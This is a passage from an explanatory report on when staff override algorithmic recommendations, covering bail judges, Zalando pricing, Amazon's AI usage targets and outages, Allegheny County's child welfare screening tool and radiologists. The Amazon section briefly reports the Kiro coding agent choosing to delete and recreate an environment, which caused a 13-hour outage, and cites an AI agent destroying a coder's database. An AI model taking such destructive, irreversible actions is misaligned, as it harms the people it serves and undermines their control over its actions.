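The weaker and better judges differed in how they used private information, such as notes in the file that did not count towards the score. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of misconduct. They were also more willing to release people whose file contained a warning from a pretrial officer, even though such warnings did predict it well. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones put more weight on race, while the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

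The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually granted by a different judge, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) includes a graph showing the weaker judges' release rate about 12 points down at its lowest. The extra detentions did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

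Some of the better judges' success may come from the conditions they set rather than from better predictions. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and similar conditions, and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision before trial. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, these judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they released the same people as their colleagues. That would still be a good use of private information, since a judge has to know about a drug problem to order treatment for it. But it would support teaching judges about treatment more than it would support trusting their hunches about who is dangerous.

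Experience helped the vending workers but made no clear difference for judges. Feedback may explain this. A worker who returns to a machine can see what sold out, but a judge who wrongly detains someone never learns that the person would have come to court. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. This would help, but it could also make judges too cautious, because they would learn only about the times they were too lenient. Police work was the only background that predicted performance. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

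Public scrutiny did not make the judges better at choosing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Recommendations can also shield judges from blame for leniency. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's argument that a recommendation can set a default.

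### The case against disagreement for its own sake

An employer worried about automation bias might tell staff to challenge the AI more often. The bail study suggests this could easily make decisions worse, because most of the judges already disagreed with the algorithm often and badly. Most of the evidence Green reviewed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* also suggests people tend to override algorithms in harmful ways.

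People may also disagree with the wrong recommendations. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) describes an online experiment in which some participants could adjust recommendations before they became final. Participants were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and made smaller changes when they did. Overall, their adjustments made the decisions worse. A limit like the vending retailer's would not solve this problem, because it relies on people knowing which of their objections are good.

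Being allowed to adjust recommendations did make participants more willing to choose an algorithm. When they had to hand over the decision completely, 66% preferred an algorithm to an equally accurate person, and the share was seven percentage points higher when they could adjust the recommendation. A company whose staff would otherwise refuse to use a good system might accept a few bad adjustments to get them to use it, but the system would have to be clearly better than its staff for this to be worthwhile.

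The case for allowing overrides is that some people know things the system does not, and a ban would waste that knowledge. When they had to choose, the vending workers reduced stock without losing sales. A minority of judges beat an algorithm, though most of their colleagues could not. The practical task is to keep the helpful overrides and reject the rest, which the fashion retailer Zalando has tried to do by forecasting which overrides will help.

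### Zalando's filter

An algorithm at Zalando sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range, can override it to lower a price further. They follow trends closely and may notice that a style is going out of fashion before this shows in the sales data. But they propose the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can set different prices in Germany and Italy. The average category has about 39,000 products, which is probably why managers don't set prices country by country.

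*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that blocked these overrides. The first covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' discounts that looked worst in the company's forecasts of profit margin under each price. Managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking their discounts raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because profit was low to start with. In one half of the sample, products made a loss on average at the managers' prices.

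In the second experiment, Zalando blocked all overrides, whether they looked good or bad, for a random part of its range in eight countries for 13 days. This had no clear effect on total profit. Blocking the half that looked better reduced profit, while blocking the half that looked worse seemed to increase it, although that increase could be due to chance. Zalando might have concluded from the total alone that its managers made no difference.

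Both experiments were short for a business that has to clear its stock by the end of the season. A discount that loses money over a fortnight might still prevent a warehouse full of unsold sandals in September, so the results may underrate the managers' decisions.

The researchers suggest blocking only the overrides that the forecast rates as poor. This filter can allow thirty good overrides in a row, which a limit of two cannot. But it uses the company's forecasts to assess overrides by a manager who may be disputing those forecasts. If she knows that nobody will want a certain boot next month, and the sales data don't show it yet, the filter may block her when her judgment is most useful. A limit lets her choose which overrides to make. Zalando could also address the cause of many bad overrides by making it easy to discount a product in only one country.

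### Where a limit fails

A limit on overrides works best when the system's mistakes are small and spread out. Suppose a retailer has 100 machines with 30 products each, workers can override two items per machine, and the system stocks too much of 60 of the 3,000 items. If the mistakes fall at random, few machines will have more than two, and workers who spot every mistake could correct 57 or 58. If all 60 are in two machines, because the offices around them have closed for a holiday, workers can correct only four, even though the system is just as accurate overall.

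This hardly matters for a few unsold drinks. But if a hospital's dosing software started reading children's weights in pounds as kilograms, it would recommend more than twice the right dose for every child, and a pharmacist with two overrides per shift could protect only two of them. A hard limit would also be difficult to reconcile with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to reverse any output.

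Limiting overrides can cause problems when mistakes are rare and serious, even if they never cluster. A vending worker can look at a whole machine and pick the two worst recommendations, but a pharmacist or a caseworker sees cases one at a time. She has to guess whether to use an override now or save it for something worse later in the day. If she saves it and nothing worse comes up, she has accepted advice she thought was wrong because of the limit. An experiment that measures average results is also unlikely to reveal the danger, because a disaster that happens once in several years will probably not happen during the trial.

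An employer could keep a limit on overrides for routine cases but exempt any case where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. It could also let staff go over the limit by reporting a fault, without counting the report against them, and have someone check the system the same day. If ten pharmacists all ran out of overrides on the same morning, the hospital should suspect a software fault before it questions their judgment.

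## Amazon: rewards for using AI, outages and the review of code

Amazon set a target for how many of its software developers should use AI, whereas the vending retailer limited how often workers could overrule it. Developers use AI tools to write code, to look up how a system works and, increasingly, to change systems directly. An engineer still decides which code and advice to accept, and which changes a tool may make without approval. She could meet a target for using AI and still reject every suggestion, so the pressure to agree is weaker than under naviHealth's 1% goal. But using AI, or appearing to, leaves her less time to check its work.

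### The leaderboard

According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and in early 2026 it began tracking how many tokens staff used. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes, and using large numbers of them is expensive.

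One leaderboard, KiroRank, ranked staff by their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI platform for developers. Some employees tried to raise their token counts, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. In Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026), employees said that colleagues did this by using MeshClaw, a new in-house tool for building AI agents, to automate work nobody needed.

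Amazon said token counts would not affect performance reviews. Roytburg (2026) reports in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* that several employees suspected managers looked at them anyway. Another employee told the newsletter Big Technology that not using AI to write documents when teammates did would mean "I'll just end up in Focus", Amazon's performance management tool. Staff who expect this will feel pressure to use AI whatever the official policy is.

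Amazon shut KiroRank down in late May 2026. The company told reporters that a group of employees had built the tracker informally and that it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI just for the sake of it. Amazon also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, but an engineer who has good reason to write a delicate change by hand still gets no credit.

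### An agent that deleted its environment

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers what they are spending. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let the Kiro coding agent make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*.

Amazon replied in February that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said someone had set up a role with the wrong permissions, which could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company also said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

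These explanations are compatible. A wrong permission can allow a tool to delete something, and deleting it can also be the tool's mistake. The permission matters more for giving people a chance to disagree, because they have no recommendation to override unless someone has set up the agent to stop and ask before it acts.

### A bad week for the online shop

Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a single week in March 2026. NDTV describes two of them, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. This incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was one of the triggers. An outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders. According to the documents, it happened because someone changed the live system without following a formal documentation and approval process.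 NDTV's account of the documents does not link that outage to AI.

Treadwell called engineers to a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note about a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that faults spread widely. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' common features and described best practices and safeguards for some new uses of AI as "not yet fully established". Treadwell also said in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

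Amazon rejected much of this in a public statement. It said the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. It called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false", and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a spokesperson also told Fortune that the meeting was a regular weekly one and that junior engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

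### What remains disputed

Amazon and the newspapers disagree about how much AI contributed to the outages, and they may be counting different things. Amazon's figure of one covers only the incidents reviewed at the meeting, which came from a single week. The briefing note described a trend since the third quarter of 2025, and Amazon has not published a list of the earlier incidents.

It is also unclear whether Amazon introduced the approval rule. The Financial Times says the rule was in the briefing note, and Amazon says it introduced no such rule. Both would be right if Amazon dropped the plan. NDTV also describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document their changes and have two people review them. As described, the reset applied whether or not engineers had used AI, so Amazon could have introduced it and still truthfully deny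 a special rule for AI.

The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident involving AI. Amazon first called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". By March, according to the newspaper, the company was saying that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Several engineers also blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents. Amazon disputes this. If the engineers are right, Amazon was losing people who could review changes while it pushed for more AI use.

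Amazon's own account of the outdated wiki describes an engineer accepting wrong advice from an AI tool, which is more relevant to overreliance than whether AI wrote any code. It is unclear how easily the engineer could have found out that the wiki was out of date. If checking would have taken a minute, this looks like automation bias, but if the page had no date and the engineer had no one to ask, the documentation was more at fault. None of the reports shows that a usage target made the engineer more trusting of the tool.

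### An extra step for accepting advice

The sign-off rule that the Financial Times reported would have created extra work for junior engineers who accepted the AI's advice, whereas the Home Office's immigration tool created extra work for caseworkers who rejected its advice. Adding a step before engineers can accept advice is sensible if a wrong acceptance can stop people from shopping for six hours and a wrong refusal wastes an engineer's afternoon.

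The drawback is that the rule would have relied on engineers to say when AI had helped them, and someone in a hurry could have chosen not to. It would also have conflicted with the 80% target, because developers would have had to wait longer when they used AI, as Amazon was urging them to do. Requiring review for every change to a critical system avoids both problems and would also have covered the 5 March outage, which was far more costly.

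A second reviewer helps only if they read the code. If two people each catch 60% of faults and work independently, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If the second assumes that the first was careful and only skims, together they catch little more than 60%. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer who said that people now rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's opinion, but if the behaviour is common, requiring a second reviewer will not achieve much.

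### What a usage target leaves out

Suppose one developer asks an AI tool a single question on Monday and ignores the answer, while another uses it all week and accepts whatever it produces. A third tries it on an old payment system, finds that its code keeps calling functions that don't exist, and goes back to writing the code herself. The first two meet a weekly usage target. The third misses it from the following week, even though she may be the only one who has thought about when the tool is reliable.

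Token counts have the same weakness, and they also make a developer who is reading code carefully look idle. Suppose a developer has 30 hours a week for coding. She takes half an hour to produce a change with AI and another half hour to check it. One change in ten has a serious fault, and her checks catch four out of five of these faults.

| | Checks every change | Checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week | 30 | 60 |
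| Faulty changes produced | 3 | 6 |
| Faults that get through | 0.6 | 6 |

If she stops checking, she doubles both her token count and her output, and ten times as many faults get through. A manager will see the doubled output on Friday, but the faults may take months to appear, when someone else may be maintaining the code. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Nolan that it is "very easy to measure throughput increase" but hard to establish what happens afterwards. His company has an interest in saying so, but the example of the invented developer's week makes his claim plausible.

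She could also check with AI, which would use more tokens, so a usage target might encourage checks such as asking a second model to look for faults. Checks that don't involve AI, such as asking the colleague who built the system, don't count toward the target.

### Why an employer might set one anyway

People often stick with the methods they know, and a developer who tried an AI tool two years ago and found it poor may not realise how much it has improved. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that without an incentive to try something new, "most of us won't". Luria also said that Amazon's leaderboard didn't "sound very healthy", so he thinks people need an incentive but that a bad one does damage.

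In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many more people tried the assistant for the first time, but queries per person clustered at the 200 mark, and 31% of queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

The company later revised its incentives and halved the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't yet. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task ones made up about 90% of the drop. The researchers could not distinguish the fall in new questions about work from chance. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because staff no longer spent time on queries they didn't need.

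This is good evidence that a target can get people to start using AI and that a high target can waste their time. But part of the benefit may have come from the other changes to the incentives. The study also counted queries and didn't measure whether employees checked the answers, so an employee who asked 100 sensible questions a month and believed every reply would look like a success.

The lower target worked better, which suggests making usage targets temporary. An employer could require everyone to try a tool on a few real tasks, then stop tracking how much they use it and ask what they found.

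### Amazon's second attempt

Amazon moved part of the way towards this on 27 October 2026, when it published new guidelines for software engineers. In an accompanying memo, the senior engineer Terk Terkowitz wrote that if current AI tools do not help with someone's work, "that is a finding, not a failing". *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Terkowitz asked engineers to document the reason, share it with their peers and take it to their manager. The developer with the old payment system could now present her experience as good judgement, and her colleagues would learn from it, which they would not if she privately decided to ignore the tool.

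The memo also called measures such as token use and lines of code "deeply flawed", but Amazon kept them. Its leaders said the measures had correlated well with results and that teams using AI the most were delivering more. That may be true, but strong teams may also adopt new tools sooner, and some of the results Amazon tracks are themselves counts of code changes. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo doesn't say whether the measures affect formal reviews or promotions. The memo does say that engineers can appropriately use them when thinking about their careers, so an ambitious engineer will probably conclude that they matter for advancement.

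Terkowitz advised managers to ask why the lightest users avoid AI and whether the heaviest users' output has risen to match their use. This is fairer than questioning only the lightest users, though the question for heavy users covers how much they deliver, not how many faults they let through. Some people will always be in the bottom tenth of users, even on a team where everyone uses AI sensibly.

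### Leaderboards, reviews and spending caps elsewhere

Something similar happened at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked about 85,000 workers by token use. Roytburg reports that it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million per worker. The leaderboard came down after press coverage. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy spending, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. One exceptional engineer's results are a poor guide to what would happen if everyone else spent as much on tokens.

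Some employers assess staff on their use of AI. Toby Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, told staff in a 2025 memo that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. By September 2026 he was complaining about "slop grenades", which Osmonbekov describes as AI-generated emails and code that colleagues have to spend time reviewing.

Rising costs have given employers another reason to stop encouraging unlimited AI use. Amazon ended its leaderboard partly because needless tasks used computing capacity it had to pay for. Osmonbekov also cites an Axios report that an unnamed company accidentally spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude models in one month because it had not limited employees' use. Kervin (2026) reports in *Salesforce sets monthly AI spending limits by job role* that Salesforce now caps monthly AI spending at between $100 and $1,000 per person, depending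 on the job, and asks for a business case for anything larger. A cap makes tokenmaxxing harder but is no better than a target at distinguishing good use from bad. An engineer near her limit might even skip a second AI check to stay under it.

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some employers require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the article at length. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford University, told the Post that "you can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value". According to a report he co-authored, mandates may raise productivity at first, but employees later tend to feel devalued and look for ways to comply without thinking. He recommends letting employees experiment and share what worked. If they also shared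 what failed, as Amazon's memo asks, their colleagues would know where to be careful.

Employees who are required to use AI may also misreport how useful it is. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them. A company that relies on their accounts to decide where AI works will then expand its use in the wrong places. Employees may also be penalized whether or not they use AI, since supervisors in the Meyers experiments trusted people less for using it.

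### What employers say they reward

The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Where AI breaks—or breaks through* gives the broadest figures. In the first half of 2026, IBM surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 14 geographies and 21 industries, and separately about 8,400 employees in 28 geographies. Among the executives:

- 81% said their organisation rewards employees for building AI-related skills.
- 64% said it rewards people who question AI outputs when something seems off.
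- 43% said employees do not feel safe raising concerns about AI outputs.
- 35% said it is still unclear who has the authority to challenge or override AI recommendations.

On these figures, most employers already reward questioning, so the gap of 17 percentage points is smaller than headlines about tokenmaxxing might suggest. But the executives were describing their own organisations, and IBM had selected people directly involved in AI decisions, who may have an overly favourable view. "Reward" could mean anything from a bonus to praise in a meeting. Among employees, 52% said people fail to challenge AI outputs when they should.

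The survey also asked how organisations measure success with AI. The most common main measure was adoption or usage (27%), just ahead of productivity (26%). Only 6% mainly measured results for customers or citizens, who are often the first people harmed when staff accept a bad recommendation.

IBM sells AI and the consulting services that the report's advice calls for, so it benefits if executives conclude that they need to reorganise. It claims that companies good at both AI and organisational change have up to 73% higher revenue growth, but this figure relies on what those companies said about their own finances. Successful companies may also have more money for training and reorganisation.

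IBM's recommendation that staff document their reasons for overriding AI could backfire. It reports that 85% of the companies it calls "top performers" require this. Unless those companies also ask for reasons when staff accept a recommendation, staff have to justify only their disagreements with the AI, as with the Home Office's immigration tool.

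## Child welfare call screeners who overrode faulty risk scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has a clear rule about who can override an AI recommendation, unlike some of the organisations in IBM's survey. Staff on its child welfare hotline can disagree with a computer's risk score, but they need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with one of the highest scores. During the tool's first 17 months, a software fault produced wrong scores for some families. Producing wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, but the accident gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people follow them.

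### From a phone call to a score

*Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* (Hurley, 2018) describes a hotline call in November 2016, in which a preschool teacher told call screener Timothy Byrne what a three-year-old girl had said about a man. A screener like Byrne has to recommend whether the county should investigate a family he knows only from the caller and the county's records.

State law requires Allegheny County to investigate every report of abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate other reports, most of which allege neglect. Screeners used to search the records by hand, with little guidance on how to weigh what they found. They dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to an older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

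The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, combines hundreds of items from sources such as earlier reports, jail records and mental health treatment records into a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). It doesn't show whether an allegation is true. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and it displayed the highest score that any child in the family received on either prediction.

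The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor makes the decision. The first version of the tool labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" when the removal score was 18 or more. To dismiss such a case, the supervisor had to go through an override process and give a written reason, much as Home Office caseworkers must when they reject advice. The label was misleading, because staff dismissed about a third of the cases with that label.

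### Two scores for the same family

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) attributes the faulty scores to database queries, some of which returned zero when they should have returned a family's history. A family with four earlier reports could therefore be scored as if it had none. The researchers later recalculated the scores from the correct records. Most were the same as the displayed scores or close to them, but the errors had put some families on the wrong side of the threshold for a mandatory investigation.

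The researchers therefore had two scores for each case, one that staff had seen and one that they had not. If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was. They did not:

| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
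| 11–15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" | Either | 66% |
| "Mandatory" | Not mandatory | 57% |

Staff were especially good at catching scores that were too low. When a case should have been labelled mandatory, they investigated it about equally often whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. They did less well with scores that were too high. These clearly affected their decisions only in the top range, where staff investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had labelled mandatory by mistake. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations, so the 57% isn't an error rate.

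A correct score is only a prediction, so staff who agreed with it weren't necessarily right. Investigation results are better evidence. Among families with a displayed score of 11–15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators could not see the score, so they weren't copying it, but they could see much of the same family history.

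The screeners' behaviour changed when the tool arrived, which suggests they didn't just ignore it and read the records, although doing so would have produced a similar pattern. They still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but among cases whose correct score fell in the "mandatory" range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The score, the label and the approval rule were introduced together, so these figures can't show how much each contributed.

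De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the tool's inputs. The screeners seem to have corrected many wrong scores without knowing that the tool was faulty. Their task was easier than that of bail judges, most of whom failed to outperform a working algorithm, because the screeners only had to notice a faulty tool's mistakes.

### The dispute about race

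Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide alone. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, they reran their original study with corrected data from the county. The table shows the share of children the county investigated, or would have investigated, when it had a choice. The last row uses the researchers' counts of children in the mandatory range.

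| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, investigating scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, investigating only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The researchers' main comparison, between 17.9 and 7.1, is slightly unfair to the tool, because following it at that cut-off would have meant investigating about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. But the stricter rule in the last row would have led to investigations of only 27% and still produced a larger gap than staff did. The finding therefore doesn't depend on choosing a cut-off that makes the tool look bad.

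Staff narrowed the gap partly by giving less weight to a family's past contact with public agencies, which is more common among Black families. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who set aside a ten-year-old prison record because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

An Associated Press investigation, available from the Pulitzer Center, reported that the tool had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for mandatory investigation. County officials called the research "hypothetical" and said that staff could always override the tool. The county never planned to let the tool decide alone, but the research indicates what could happen if staff stopped disagreeing with it, a real possibility in any office where managers discourage overrides.

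*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) argues that the proper comparison is with staff before they had the tool. The paper discloses that Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and still work with the county. Using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, the three researchers found that the tool reduced a racial gap of 10.9 points by 3.3 points. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the improvement lasted among the highest-risk reports, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default.

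They also found that reports that staff had dismissed shortly before a child's removal from home became 22% less common for white children and 11% less common for Black children. The drawback was that more of the investigations in the highest-risk group did not lead to a removal. The results are a reasonable argument for making some overrides harder if the default is good. Dismissing a report about a child in danger can be much worse than making an unnecessary visit, though an investigation can itself be traumatic for a family.

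The two sets of findings are compatible, because staff using the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have alone, and may also have produced a smaller one than staff working without it. The studies' estimates of how much the tool helped differ, perhaps because Stapleton and colleagues counted children from 2015 onwards and Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports from 2010. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment by Grimon and Mills in another child protection agency, also found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities among children with low scores.

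A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and the evidence on accuracy is weak. Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for staff. With the corrected data, staff were right more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers concluded they couldn't say which was more accurate.

### What the screeners knew

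For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors to find out how staff made these decisions. They visited in 2021, several years after the fault.

Staff paid close attention to who was calling and why. Parents fighting over custody sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the score even if the child is safe. Staff overrode one high score, which the father's record seemed to have raised, because he was in jail and had no contact with the child. They investigated another case despite a low score because a relative who might be dangerous was visiting, and the tool had no record of the visit.

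The screeners knew much less about the tool. Most remembered only basic training in how to run it, and one asked a researcher how it worked. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

Screeners taught themselves how the tool scored families. They researched a family and then bet on "what this score's gonna be". Official procedure assigned each case to one screener and one supervisor, but screeners worked close together in an open office and discussed scores that looked wrong. Some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One supervisor ran it repeatedly on what seemed to be the same information and saw the score fall from 14 to 7.

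The screeners had a fairly good idea of what drove the score, including that repeated reports and younger children tended to raise it. But many thought that larger families always scored higher, when the model gave the number of children a negative weight. Some still believed that claiming public benefits raised the score, although the county had removed those records from the model in 2018. A screener who mentally lowers a score to allow for benefits is adjusting for data the model no longer uses, and colleagues who learn the habit from her will repeat the mistake.

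Keeping the model secret didn't stop staff from adjusting the inputs. One person believed that the type of allegation affected the score, and was wary of entering too many allegations if they might raise it unfairly.

### What they thought managers wanted

An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody interviewed knew of an official limit, but several thought that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken one. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted to following a high score against their own judgement.

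The team may have counted overrides for good reasons, such as looking for faults in the model. But staff who don't know what the number is for may treat it as a target. The county could have reduced this risk by telling staff what the team was looking for and discussing individual cases where an override had turned out well or badly.

Staff may also have underestimated the score's influence on them. One screener said it had never changed a recommendation. But while a researcher watched, the same screener saw a score that was high, though not high enough to carry the mandatory label, and switched from dismissing the report to investigating it, explaining, "I have to recommend it".

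Caseworkers, who carry out the investigations, sometimes added pressure in the other direction by complaining about unnecessary ones. They couldn't see the score, so a supervisor who had reluctantly followed it found the decision hard to explain to them.

The county had intended the written reasons for overrides to make staff reflect and to let them report problems with the tool. But staff often heard nothing back, or received an explanation of why the score was right. One said that giving feedback "does not feel like a two-way street". Some gave up on giving feedback, and workers said they discussed the tool's mistakes and disagreed with it less than they used to.

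### Why they caught errors

The fault left information out of the calculation, but screeners could still read it in the database, which made the fault unusually easy to catch. If the county had instead attached a stranger's criminal record to the child's father, the database and the score would both have been wrong, and only the caller could have corrected the screener.

Staff at the time had also learned to assess records without the tool, before it was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well, but their data end in 2017, too early to test this. By the time of Kawakami's visit, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, and another was unsure whether they had. A county could preserve the skill by having new screeners assess some old cases without a score.

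Screeners normally read the allegation and the family's history before running the tool, which probably also helped, because they already had an opinion to compare with the score. Several said they used the score mainly when they were undecided. This is sensible, because the score is more useful when the other evidence is balanced.

The screeners can't have learned much from results, because they almost never found out what happened to a family after their recommendation, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. They therefore more likely succeeded because they had separate evidence than because they had practice at spotting the tool's mistakes. Separate evidence could also explain why they caught errors despite knowing little about how the tool worked.

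These studies describe older predictive models that give a number without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that showing staff the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records. That risk matters more with newer AI systems that can write a fluent summary of a family's file. If the summary leaves out four earlier reports, a busy screener may never look for them.

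### The tool since the fault

The county fixed the fault and introduced a second version in late 2018 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019). At the request of staff, this version took account of the type of allegation. It also recommended dismissing some low-scoring reports, but staff could still investigate these without a supervisor's approval. A third version followed in July 2019 and was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote their paper.

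The Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (WESA, 2023) that the US Justice Department was examining whether the county's tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. The ACLU argued in *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* that the tool's design contained policy choices, and said that the county had never responded to its analysis.

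The county was still using the tool in October 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page that the tool supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The department describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", which is broader than the court-ordered removal the model was built to predict. The difference matters because some screeners might mistake a high score for a sign of immediate danger, as a supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues.

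## Hospital radiologists: questioning the tool and the fear of blame

Allegheny's call screeners usually read a family's history before they saw its risk score. Radiologists at a US teaching hospital worked in a similar order. They examined a scan, reached an opinion and only then looked at what an AI tool had found. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, describe what happened when the two differed. From January 2019 they spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments, each with its own tool:

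- In chest imaging, the tool circled possible nodules on CT scans. Nodules are small lumps in the lung that can be early cancer.
- In breast imaging, it placed shapes over the parts of a mammogram that it classified as malignant.
- In paediatric imaging, it estimated a child's "bone age" from an X-ray of the hand, which helps doctors decide whether to prescribe growth hormone.

The tools gave results without explanations. Published studies had found all three roughly as good as radiologists, but in each department the tool's result differed from the radiologist's diagnosis in most of the cases the researchers watched. Only the chest radiologists regularly changed their diagnosis in response.

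### How the chest radiologists settled a disagreement

The chest department had developed a routine:

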